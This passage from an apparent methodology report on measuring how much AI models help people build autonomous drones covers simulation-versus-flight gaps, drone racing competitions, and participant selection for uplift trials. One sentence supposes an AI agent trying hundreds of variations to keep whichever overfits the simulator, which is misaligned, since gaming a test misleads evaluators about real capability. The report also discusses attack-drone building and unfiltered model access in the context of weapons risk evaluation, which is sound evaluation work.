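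| Land on a marker | 25 cm average error | 60 cm average error, number of flights not given | Schroder and colleagues |

Performance fell every time, but an assessor can't use the table to set a standard discount for other simulations. The *AirNav* flights used different tasks from the simulation, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop. The *GRaD-Nav++* samples are small, so the drop of 17 percentage points for the practiced instructions has a wide approximate 95% confidence interval, from a gain of 7 points to a drop of 41.

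Bianco and colleagues also ran their moving-gap software in a more detailed simulator, where it succeeded in 81 of 100 runs. This is close to the 80% success rate in real flight, but ten flights are too few to confirm that the simulator predicts well, because the true real-flight rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 49% to 94%. The researchers recorded twelve flights but excluded two because no outside camera had filmed them, although the drone's own logs suggested both had succeeded. Excluding unfilmed flights is a good rule if the tester sets it beforehand. The researchers also lit the edges of the gap with LEDs, so the result doesn't show how well the drone would find an unlit gap.

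Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal part of the drop in performance before anyone flies. In Schroder and colleagues' tests, the best landing system succeeded in 84% of 150 scenarios when it ran on a desktop computer and 72% when it ran on the small onboard computer. Collisions rose from 3% to 14%, mostly because the small computer sometimes failed to plan a new path before the drone reached an obstacle. An assessor could check every team's software for this kind of fault at the cost of a small computer.

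The size of the gap also depends on what the tester measures. *ASTER* (2026) compares simulated and real flights of a drone carrying a hanging load. The drone's top speed in flight was within 6% of the simulated speed, but a single loop took 37% longer (1.34 seconds instead of 0.98). Over two loops, the difference in time was only 9%. A tester who reported only top speed would have missed the much larger error in the single-loop time.

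### Why real flights differ

Bala and colleagues measured how delay affects performance by sending a real drone's video to a computer on the ground and adding delay on purpose. The drone had to weave between flags, and its score fell the longer it took. The camera, radio link and computer already caused more than 600 milliseconds of delay in total, and adding another 250 roughly halved the score. With 500 milliseconds added, the drone could no longer complete the tightest course reliably. Motors also take time to respond. The survey *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives a motor response time of about 0.15 seconds for very small drones, while many simulators model the response as instant.

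**Lighting and image quality.** Real images have glare, shadows, noise and motion blur that simulated ones often lack. *GRaD-Nav++* also reports results for software trained on a blurry, distorted model of the room. On practiced instructions, that version succeeded in 14 of 24 simulated runs and 9 of 24 real flights. Most of its trouble was in recognizing and approaching the right object.

Motor vibration shakes the motion sensors that the software uses to estimate the drone's movement. A simulator may add random noise to the readings, but real vibration varies with motor speed and how the sensor is mounted. None of these studies measured the effect of vibration separately, so its share of the gap is unknown.

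Gusts matter most when the drone has little room to recover. Schroder and colleagues attribute the larger landing errors in real flight to wind during the final descent and to satellite positioning errors, but they don't say how much each contributed.

A drone battery's voltage drops as the battery empties and when the motors draw a lot of power, so the same command can produce less thrust. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) found that software that received the battery voltage had 15.3% less error on a real drone than similar software that didn't. An assessor should start every scored flight at about the same charge, or one team may do worse merely because it flew later.

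Errors in a simulated drone's weight and balance are easier to correct. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compared 50 simulated and 50 real flights through a narrow gap. The simulation underestimated the drone's typical peak rotation speed by 15% and its tilt by 42%. The real drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. After the researchers put the measured weight, balance and motor response into the simulator, the errors fell to 6% for rotation speed and 4% for tilt. Assessors can make the same measurements before a trial so that every team develops its software on a realistic model.

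Small differences between simulation and flight can also cause failures later in a mission. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes drones that passed the first of several gaps much as they had in simulation but failed at the second or third, so a test with a single gap would not have revealed the problem. The researchers suspect that the software's memory of the flight had gradually diverged from what it learned in simulation, and that consecutive gaps left less room to correct mistakes.

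### Simulate everything and fly a random sample

Few assessors have the resources to fly every team's software. Simulating all of it and flying only the best programs gives a poor estimate of how the rest would perform in flight.

In this invented example, eight teams submit programs, and the assessor can afford to fly only three of them, 20 times each. The last column shows what would happen if the assessor could fly all eight.

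| Program | Success in simulation | Success in flight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 70% |
| C | 85% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 65% |
| E | 60% | 55% |
| F | 55% | 50% |
| G | 50% | 45% |
| H | 45% | 45% |
| Average | 70% | 55% |

Program A did best in simulation partly because its team had tuned it to quirks of the simulator. If the assessor flies only A, B and C, they average 60% in flight, against 90% in simulation. The assessor might conclude that programs score 30 points lower in flight and estimate the flight average for all eight at 40%, when it is actually 55%. Of the 56 possible sets of three programs, the top three give the worst estimate in this example.

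Looking only at the top three programs hides the relation between simulation and flight scores. Across all eight programs, those that do better in simulation generally do better in flight, with a correlation of about 0.7. Among the top three, the correlation is −0.5, which would suggest that programs that do better in simulation do worse in flight.

If the assessor draws three programs at random, the estimate can still be wrong, but it isn't biased in either direction. C, E and G, for example, would give 58%. The calculation is:

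estimated flight average = simulated average of all programs + average of (flight score − simulated score) for the flown programs

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this method to combine a few real trials of a robot arm with many simulated ones. They choose the real trials at random and match each to a simulation of the same situation. Adding simulation let them reach similar precision with 20% to 25% fewer real trials. That reduction is modest, and in one case they describe, the simulator was too inaccurate to help at all. They randomly sampled situations for one robot program, whereas an uplift trial would sample programs from different teams, but the correction works the same way.

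In an uplift trial, the assessor should draw separately from each arm, because software written with an AI model may lose more or less in flight than other software:

uplift in flight = uplift in simulation + (average change with the model − average change without it)

Suppose uplift in simulation is 20 points. If programs written with the model lose 25 points in flight and those written without it lose 5, the uplift disappears. This could happen if an AI agent tried hundreds of variations and kept the one that scored best in the simulator. Uplift could instead be larger in flight than in simulation if the model's advice led people to allow for delay and sensor noise.

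Safety can conflict with random selection. Schroder and colleagues flew only the best of their three landing systems because the other two might have been dangerous near trees and water. That was reasonable, but nobody knows whether the simulator's ranking of the three would hold in flight. An assessor can fly weak programs inside a netted room, with a pilot ready to take over, rather than drop them from the sample and bring back the original bias.

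The best programs may still be worth extra flights, since the most capable team might matter most in a threat assessment. The assessor should report those flights separately and leave them out of the correction, unless the random draw also selected those programs.

A practical sequence is to run every program in software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop tests, then fly a random sample from each arm indoors, and then fly a random subset of those outdoors. Some competitions also move from simulation to flight, but they usually advance only the top teams.

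### When simulation alone is enough

There is a good case for relying on simulation alone to compare AI models. It is cheap, it tests every model under identical conditions, and evaluators can repeat the same test next year to show a trend. Anthropic's drone simulations provide this kind of evidence. In the *AirNav* flights, the program that led in simulation also led in reality, and two older methods that scored below 6% in simulation completed only 1 and 2 of 200 real tasks. Badithela and colleagues cite several robotics studies in which simulated rankings matched real ones well.

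Rankings are less reliable when the simulated scores are close. The *GRaD-Nav++* researchers compared three versions of their software that contained 2, 4 or 8 specialized networks. Adding up their results across all tasks gives this:

| Networks | In simulation | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 of 48 (81%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| 4 | 42 of 48 (88%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| 8 | 44 of 48 (92%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |

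The order reversed completely. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) explains that the largest version could make only 10 decisions per second on the drone's computer, so its commands came too late. A hardware-in-the-loop test would probably have revealed the problem. It would also have excluded the four rival programs, which the paper compared only in simulation because they could not run on that computer.

For human participants, the larger objection to simulation is that it leaves out the physical work. Someone has to mount the camera firmly, connect the electronics, calibrate the sensors and work out why a drone has stopped flying. Schroder and colleagues, all experienced engineers, had to replace their flight controller, the circuit board that runs the autopilot, because its motion data was too poor. A novice might have spent weeks looking for the fault in the code.

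Simulation can't show whether uplift would be larger or smaller in flight. If novices with and without an AI model both get stuck on the hardware, uplift could be large in simulation but close to zero in flight. But a model that can diagnose a fault from a flight log or a photograph of the wiring might help more with a real drone than with a simulated one.

Simulation alone is therefore enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, track a trend, or reject software that fails under easy conditions, but not to support a claim that a model enables novices to build a working drone. An assessor who can't run flight trials can test some of the hardware work that simulation leaves out by running the planted-fault test described earlier on a real drone, on a bench with its propellers removed.

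## What drone competitions and DARPA programs show about measuring autonomous flight

For about ten years, racing leagues and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have run events in which rival teams write software and an organizer has to judge fairly whose drone flies best. An uplift trial with real drones will face the same problem. None of these events measured uplift, but an assessor can learn from how they scored flights and what went wrong.

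### DARPA's programs and the first races

DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy program, which ran from 2015 to 2018, gave its research teams the same basic quadcopter. The goal was to fly it through woods and buildings at up to 20 meters per second, without satellite signals or a pilot. Because the teams flew the same model, differences in their performance came mainly from their software and choice of sensors.

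The Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, sent robots into tunnels, caves and an unfinished power plant to look for objects such as backpacks. A team earned a point for each object it correctly identified and located to within 5 meters. Teams could submit only a limited number of reports, so they couldn't score well by guessing. In the main track, teams brought their own robots, so a win could reflect a bigger budget as much as better software. In a separate virtual track, teams chose from the same set of simulated robots, and DARPA ran their software on courses they had never seen. The virtual track is the better model for an uplift trial because it separates the software from the hardware. Neither track compared the robots with human pilots.

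Early drone races needed a way to score entrants who couldn't finish. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a 2016 race with 11 teams in which the winner passed 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds. If the organizers had counted only completed runs, the winner would have scored the same as a team that passed no gates.

In 2019, Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League ran AlphaPilot, a series of four events with standardized drones and a $1 million prize. A team from Delft University of Technology won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives the winning drone's average speed as 6.8 meters per second, when the fastest drone in another 2019 competition reached only 2.5. Gabriel Kocher, a professional pilot, flew the AlphaPilot course by hand in only 6 seconds. His run gave the organizers a useful benchmark, but a single run by an expert is weak evidence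 of how people in general would do.

In 2022, the University of Zurich's Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. The university's team published the results in 2023. Swift had a stereo camera, and its developers had used motion-capture data to train part of its software. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls the setting a controlled lab. The races therefore left open whether such a system would work without the extra equipment at a venue its developers didn't control.

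### Abu Dhabi, 2025: the same drone for everyone

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League held a drone racing competition in April 2025. Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot* reports that 14 teams from university labs, research institutes and start-ups in 11 countries took part in the finals week. The organizers supplied the drones, each with one camera and basic motion sensors, and banned motion capture even during practice. Each run was two laps through 11 square gates.

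Delft won the time trial in about 17 seconds. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, reports in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* that it came third in 36.8 seconds. Both teams flew the same model of drone, so most of the gap must have come from the software. Nobody could have drawn that conclusion if the teams had built their own aircraft.

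Drones of the same model can differ. Bahnam and colleagues, the Delft team, found that motion sensor quality varied between drones. Interference from a camera cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten of their flights, two of which ended in crashes. In an uplift trial, testers could mistake the effects of a bad cable for a software problem. The tester should fly the same reference program on every drone before the trial, repeat this after repairs, and assign the drones to teams at random.

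#### Why the fastest run is a poor measure

In each round of the time trial, teams had two 15-minute slots, and only their best run counted. KAIST's team said this created a high-risk environment with numerous crashes. Delft won the time trial with software that completed 5 of its 7 flights. A slower version completed 38 of 43, but reliability counts for little when only the fastest run is scored.

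If a program finishes a share q of its flights and the flights are independent, its chance of finishing at least once in k attempts is

P(at least one finish) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With six attempts, a program that finishes only 30% of its flights has an 88% chance of recording a time, and one that finishes 90% is almost certain to record one. Allowing six attempts therefore makes two very different programs look similar. For an uplift trial, the tester should fix the number of attempts beforehand and report the share that succeeded, with the fastest time as a separate figure.

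The same event included a straight-line race in which each team had one official attempt and no trial run. This format is closer to a mission that a builder can try only once, but a single flight is a very noisy measure of a program. Ten scored flights per program, with no changes between them, would be a better compromise.

#### From simulation to the hall

Delft's team simulated six versions of its software 100 times each, and about 90% of the runs succeeded. The simulated times closely matched the real times in the hall, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate, partly because the simulator did not properly model errors in the drone's estimate of its position.

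It is harder to tell how well the whole field handled the move to real flight, because the two papers mainly describe their own teams' flights and the organizers changed the course. At a practice session in January, most teams could not fly a climb called the "ladder-up", so the organizers removed it from the final track. That makes sense for a public race, because spectators want to see drones finish, but in an uplift trial, removing a hard section could hide the effect being measured. If 40% of teams with an AI model and 5% of teams without one could fly that section, the trial would miss a difference of 35 percentage points. The tester should try out the course on people outside the trial and then keep it unchanged.

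### Did the drone beat the humans?

After the time trial, the best autonomous drones and the best human pilots met in a knockout tournament. Delft's drone won, beating three world champions in a row. The organizers' times make the victory look less decisive:

| Round | Delft's drone | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 seconds | No time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 seconds | No time |
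| Final | No time | No time |

None of the drone's opponents recorded a finishing time. The drone didn't record one in the final either, but it presumably got further than the pilot. It was probably also faster, since the two pilots racing for third place took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. But a knockout result depends on who avoids a crash in a single race, so it mixes speed with reliability and a good deal of luck.

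One team's win is also weak evidence of what other teams can do. Two other autonomous drones failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots who took 23 and 24 seconds. One was KAIST's, which had passed all 22 gates in the time-trial runs that counted but passed only 8 against a human opponent. The KAIST team concluded that most of the autonomous drones could not yet race competitively against the champions.

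At the next championship, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim beat the best drone, from the Technology Innovation Institute's TII Racing, in a best-of-nine series. They were tied at four wins each when the drone struck a gate in the last race, according to Fast Company Middle East. Nine races give more evidence than one, but still too little to show which is the better racer. With four wins in nine, the drone's true chance of winning a race could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

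The January event also shows why measuring a trend requires a fixed course. The organizers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), gives TII Racing's best lap as 12.032 seconds and Delft's as 12.832. It also quotes the organizing body's chief executive as saying that teams were flying faster and more consistently than in the first season. But Delft averaged about 8.3 seconds a lap in 2025. The 2026 course was presumably longer or harder, so the lap times can't be used to test his claim. Assessments that compare AI models from year to year should keep at least one course unchanged and secret.

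### The AI Grand Prix

In the 2026 AI Grand Prix, organized by the US defense company Anduril and its partners, individuals and teams of up to eight first race a simulated drone. The best then fly a real one in California, and the best of those race in Ohio for a share of $500,000 and a possible job at Anduril. Everyone flies the same model of drone and may change only the software. The final is scheduled for November 2026, according to Drone Champions League's *News & Press*, so there is no winner yet.

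The simulated stage has two rounds. The first has a few highlighted gates against a plain background, and the second takes place in a realistic 3D scan. An easy first round can show whether a team has working software at all, which would be useful in an uplift trial with less experienced participants.

Advancing only the top teams creates the selection problem described in the previous section. AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* make this worse by letting teams sponsored by the founding partners or other sponsors go straight to the physical stage, so those teams may have no simulation score to compare with their flights. An uplift trial could keep the stages, but every team should go through the simulator, and the tester should choose at random which programs to fly.

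### Hidden courses and independent scoring

Racing teams usually know the course in advance. In Abu Dhabi, teams could practice on the official track for 30 to 60 minutes a day during the ten days before the event. According to the AI Grand Prix website, entrants will get a simulator that includes the qualifying course and can attempt the course at any time during the qualifying period.

Practice on a course can hide a serious weakness in the software. KAIST's gate-detection program was unreliable when the team arrived in Abu Dhabi, because the hall looked very different from its training tracks. The team collected more images there, adjusted the program and finished in the top three. On a hidden course with no practice, the same software might well have crashed the drone. Both results would be informative, so an uplift trial could score each program before and after a day's work, as with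 the repainted rover, using an unfamiliar course each time. If teams with an AI model did better than teams without one only after the day's work, the model would be helping them adapt software rather than write software that works anywhere.

The tester also needs someone independent to record the flights. In Delft's semi-final, the organizers' radio timing gave 16.59 seconds and the drone's own data gave 16.56, so the choice of timing source hardly affected the result. Classifying failures takes much more judgment. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps with their most reliable software to hardware or to the development process. They still counted those mishaps, but another team might have left them out and reported a success rate close to 100%. The rules should define a hardware fault before the first flight, and a scorer who doesn't know which teams had the AI model should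 decide each case.

### Why a race cannot measure uplift

People choose to enter these races, and most who reach a final are very good. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports on a Czech team that reached the final ten from a field of thousands in a race with identical single-camera drones, probably the AI Grand Prix. The finalists' performance shows what exceptional engineers can do, but gives almost no idea of how a beginner would do, with or without an AI model.

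The courses are also designed to be flown. The gates in Abu Dhabi were all the same size and shape, and Delft's software worked out its position by comparing the gates it saw with a map of where they should be. Its developers acknowledge that it relies heavily on the gates being rectangular, whereas human pilots adapt to other shapes without any training. The gates were essential because matte curtains around the hall gave the software little else to navigate by. Nobody moved the gates from their mapped positions, hid them or put up false ones, as an opponent might.

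A German competition comes closer to an ordinary mission than a race does. SPRIND's *Decisions from the Air* (2026) describes a final in which seven teams' drones had to work without a pilot or satellite navigation. One task was to deliver a package to house number 14, in front of the red bicycle. Another was to find an injured person in a blue shirt in a wood. The drones had to interpret descriptions of things they had never seen, which a race through gates doesn't test.

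The most important difference from an uplift trial is that no race assigned a group to work without AI help. "AI versus human" in Abu Dhabi meant onboard software against a person with a remote control, whereas both sides in an uplift trial would be people writing software. The AI Grand Prix allows generative AI tools if teams disclose them in writing, so its organizers could compare teams that used them with teams that didn't. That comparison would be unreliable because teams choose for themselves whether to use the tools.

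Suppose that 70% of experienced teams and 20% of inexperienced teams qualify, whether or not they use AI tools. If 80 of the 100 teams that use the tools are experienced, 60 of the 100 will qualify. If 40 of the 100 teams that don't use them are experienced, 40 of the 100 will qualify. The tools would seem to raise the qualification rate by 20 percentage points, even though their true uplift is zero.

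A racing league could avoid this by randomly assigning teams to use or not use an AI model, but few entrants competing for a large prize would accept a ban on useful tools. A separate event after the season would be more practical. The league already has the drones, the simulator, the hall and the timing equipment, and it could pay every participant the same fee whether or not they finish.

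## Choosing participants

After deciding whose uplift to measure, the assessor must recruit people who belong to that group. Four cohorts cover most people outside a state program who might try to build an autonomous drone.

| Cohort | Definition | What a trial with them can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | Have never built a drone or written more than a few lines of code | Whether the model can replace most of a builder's skills |
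| Programmers without robotics experience | Write software regularly but have never run it on a robot | Whether the model can supply the robotics |
| Hobby drone builders | Have assembled a drone and set up its autopilot, but have never written navigation or vision software | Whether the model can supply the autonomy software |
| Professional roboticists | Write software for real robots as their job | How much working time the model saves |

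Suppose people from each cohort get four weeks to make a drone follow a small rover without satellite signals. These invented results are for a single model:

| Cohort | Finish without the model | Finish with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | 0% | 4% | 4 points |
| Programmers | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Hobby builders | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Professionals | 95%, in about 70 hours | 97%, in about 55 hours | 2 points |

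The model lets about a third of the programmers and hobby builders finish a task they otherwise couldn't. Nearly all the professionals would have finished without it, but it saves them about 15 hours. A trial with professionals should therefore measure time as well as success, and a trial with novices needs an easier task.

### Novices

A single case can establish little about how much AI helps people build autonomous drones. For *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the freelance journalist Matt Smith spent months trying to build an autonomous attack drone with help from four AI chatbots. In July 2026 his drone flew a preset route on its own, then crashed.

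Smith got a drone into the air with few technical skills, but free autopilot software can already fly a preset route, and he had also hired human drone experts. Without a comparison group of novices who had the same human help but no chatbots, nobody can tell what the chatbots added. The crash isn't reassuring either, because a single failed attempt is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%.

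Even with a control group, a trial of novices provides little evidence if almost nobody finishes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks in the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

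The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Because so few people finished, the result was compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial was more informative about cell culture, one of the three core tasks, because more people managed it (68.8% with AI and 55.3% without). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though people with AI succeeded about six days earlier.

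Expert advice and pilot tests made the other two core tasks look much easier than they were. Before a drone trial, the assessor should have perhaps ten people from the intended cohort try the task without AI. If none finishes, the task is probably too hard to measure uplift in that cohort.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. In their trial, participants who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Drone novices might gain more, at least on software, because a simulator can expose a bad program within minutes, whereas a mistake with living cells may take days to appear. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with current ones.

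### Programmers without robotics experience

The closest published experiment to a drone uplift trial is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Anthropic recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers, none of whom had extensive experience with robots, and randomly divided them into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. In August 2025, each team had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball.

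The work had three phases. In the first, the teams drove the dog with the manufacturer's controller. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with a laser), and write a program to steer it. In the third, the dog had to find and fetch the ball without a person steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. Neither got the dog to fetch the ball on its own, though the team with Claude came close. Claude helped most with connecting to the dog. The team without it believed a false claim online, discarded the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime, so the organizers gave it a hint. Once the team without Claude had a camera connection, it was faster at writing a steering program and tracking the dog's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine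 times as much code, some of which was arguably a distraction.

In a second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 attempted most of the same work three times. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

| | Four tasks that both teams finished | Those four plus detecting the ball | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
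| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | About 10 minutes | About 12 minutes | 1,045 |

No human team worked with Opus 4.7, so the last row doesn't measure uplift, but it suggests that a repeat of the trial would need harder tasks, since anyone with a current model might finish most of the old ones quickly. Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers was able to program this, so experience still made a difference at the hardest step.

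#### What two teams can support

The team with Claude took about half as long on the shared tasks, but the study compared only two teams. If Claude had no effect, the team that had it would still finish first about half the time. Two teams without Claude would also have differed in speed, and nobody knows by how much. In the first phase, for example, the team with Claude was faster even though it wasn't using Claude, because it got the handheld controller while the other team had to download a phone app.

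Dividing a team's data into smaller units doesn't add more teams to the study. Anthropic reports that the team without Claude used more negative language, with a p-value of 0.0017. The test it used can't produce a value below about 0.02 when comparing four people with four, so the analysis must have counted units smaller than a person, such as stretches of conversation. Because teammates share the same setbacks, their remarks are not independent evidence about the effect of AI.

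The experiment shows that four programmers with Claude could complete most of an unfamiliar robotics project in a day. It also gives a good reason to test hardware connections in a larger trial. It can't support the claim that Claude doubles the speed of such teams in general.

The choice of participants may have widened the gap between the two teams. All eight used Claude every day, and the members of the team without it said that losing it felt strange. Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less familiar with AI. The organizers' hint may have narrowed the gap by helping the team without Claude finish tasks sooner.

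### Experienced engineers

Highly skilled people may gain nothing from a model that helps others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 software developers working on projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, but the developers believed afterward that AI had made them 20% faster. An assessor therefore can't rely on participants' own estimates of uplift.

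The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI substantially speeding up people working in unfamiliar code, which is what a programmer new to drones would face. The same tool could therefore slow down a roboticist maintaining a familiar navigation program and speed up a newcomer trying to understand it.

Sixteen developers were enough for a useful estimate because each did many short tasks, some with AI and some without, so differences in skill between them mattered much less. This design would work for a series of small drone repairs but not for one long project, because someone who has already built the software once would find it much easier the second time.

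METR, the research organization that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first (METR, 2026). With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also affected who took part. By February 2026, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered the trial very weak evidence of how much.

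Professional roboticists would probably be just as reluctant to give up their tools. A drone trial should assign everyone the same task and recruit only people who agree, before learning which group they will join, to work in either one.

In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025), an engineering professor, describes an AI-written control station that runs on the drone itself. Digital Watch's *Scientists use AI to teach drones to program themselves* says the work took just over 100 hours and reports a roughly twentyfold gain in speed. Burke's project is good evidence that an expert can get working drone software from AI models, but again there was no control against which to measure the time saved.

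Professionals also have to do the work themselves. *Chat with UAV* (2025) recruited 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots, but asked them to watch short clips of drones controlled by different systems and say which they preferred. Their answers don't measure how hard each system was to build, and an impressive clip may come from software that took months to develop.

### Individuals or teams

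Testing 120 people individually gives 120 separate results, while testing them in teams of three gives only 40. Individuals are therefore the more efficient choice if the threat is a lone builder. If the threat is a small group, the trial needs teams, because a model may help a group differently than it helps one person.

A trial of individuals could overstate the uplift to a group, because teammates fill gaps in each other's knowledge. Suppose a task depends on one fact that 20% of programmers know. Without AI, someone working alone has a 20% chance of knowing it, while the chance that at least one member of a three-person team knows it is 49% (1 − 0.8³). If the model always supplies the fact, it adds 80 percentage points for individuals and 51 for teams.

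AI may also change how a team works. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, the team without Claude asked 44% more questions, while members of the team with Claude each worked mainly with their own copy of it. This let them try several approaches at once, but it also led them to abandon a nearly correct solution for tracking the dog's position, which they returned to later.

The assessor should assign each team as a whole to one arm, because a participant with the model would share its answers with teammates who don't have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of random assignment to how participants can affect each other. For a trial of small skilled teams, two programmers and one hobby drone builder per team would be a sensible mix. The assessor should form the teams before randomly choosing which ones get the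 model.

### Screening by a practical test

Job titles and self-descriptions are poor guides to skill. A "robotics hobbyist" may have written a vision program or only assembled one kit from instructions. A practical test before random assignment would show the difference.

The test for choosing participants should set both a minimum and a maximum level of prior training. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Amazon's study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as a non-expert in chemistry, a participant needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have completed a degree in it. For nuclear weapons, the study set no minimum and a maximum of two courses in nuclear science.

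A screening test for programmers without robotics experience could set a minimum skill level by asking applicants to repair a short program in an hour without AI. It could set a maximum by asking a question about a recorded drone flight that only someone with navigation experience is likely to answer. Applicants who want a paid place might deliberately get that question wrong, so the assessor should also check their work history and published code. The test should use different problems from the trial, or it will teach participants part of the answer.

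The assessor can also use the scores to pair teams with similar scores, then randomly give the model to one team in each pair. This makes strong teams less likely to end up mostly in one arm.

Screening can't correct for recruiting in only one place. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most uplift studies will use college students, who are probably already motivated and familiar with AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates. Drone clubs and community workshops would provide a wider range of people, including older hobbyists with excellent hands-on skills who have never used a coding agent.

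### Practice with AI tools

A participant who uses a powerful model badly may gain less from it than a determined builder would. Most of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, thought that participants in safety tests should already know how to use AI tools or receive training. Some also warned that people with access to AI may rely on it too much.

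Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before randomly assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it, although many tasks involved things they could have photographed. A drone trial could instead have all participants spend two days using a coding agent on an unrelated project, such as a robot that sorts blocks. That would be long enough for them to learn that a model can read an error log or propose a test, and that its confident answers can be wrong.

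Both arms should take this practice course. If only the group with the model took it, the measured uplift would include anything useful the course taught about programming. An assessor who wants to know what untrained people would gain can add a third arm with the model but no course, though this requires more participants.

### Pay, motivation and length

Short user studies pay participants little because they take little time and effort. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes a robot-programming study in which 12 people with little or no experience each took part for about 75 minutes and received a $15 gift card. That is enough for a study comparing two ways of programming a robot arm, but hardly anyone would spend weeks debugging a drone for that amount.

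Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. A drone trial could also pay by the hour and add a bonus for working software, since hourly pay alone gives people no reason to hurry and a prize alone may lead weak teams to quit. The trial should pay both arms on the same terms.

Unequal dropout can create false uplift. Suppose 12 of 40 teams without the model quit out of frustration, and half of them would otherwise have finished. If the assessor counts every team that quits as a failure, the control group's success rate falls by 15 percentage points. Some real builders would quit too, so the assessor shouldn't simply leave these teams out. Asking every team why it stopped would help separate boredom with the trial from an obstacle that would also have stopped a real project.

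The length of the trial affects whether uplift looks like a new ability or saved time. Suppose 50% of teams with the model and 10% without it finish within a week, but after eight weeks the figures are 70% and 60%. The uplift is 40 percentage points at the first deadline and 10 at the second. In Project Fetch, the team without Claude got its lidar working only near the end of the day, so if the day had been slightly shorter, the result would have been a failure rather than a delay. The trial should last as long as the builders in the threat scenario could plausibly keep working, and the evaluators should record results every week.

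### Vetting for misuse

An uplift trial can teach some participants the skills that worry the assessor. If the trial tests the model's full ability, participants also get a version of the model without the usual filters. The assessor should therefore check applicants' identities and references, interview them, and turn away anyone who seems more interested in weapons than in the task. This screening should happen before random assignment so that it affects both arms equally.

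Vetting makes participants' intentions less like those of real attackers, but the trial still needs to match attackers' skills and resources. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a fictional attacker's life history and motives to help them plan from that person's point of view. A team making a drone follow a rover does not need such a role.

Participants' access to the model also needs limits. Hong and colleagues' participants could use the AI models only in supervised sessions, on computers and phones that the study supplied. A drone trial could do the same, record all conversations with the participants' consent, and keep the finished software. Ethics reviewers will have their own conditions, and export rules may restrict which nationalities can take part. Hobby builders need the closest checks because they already have aircraft at home and could use what they learn on them.

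## Choosing the control condition

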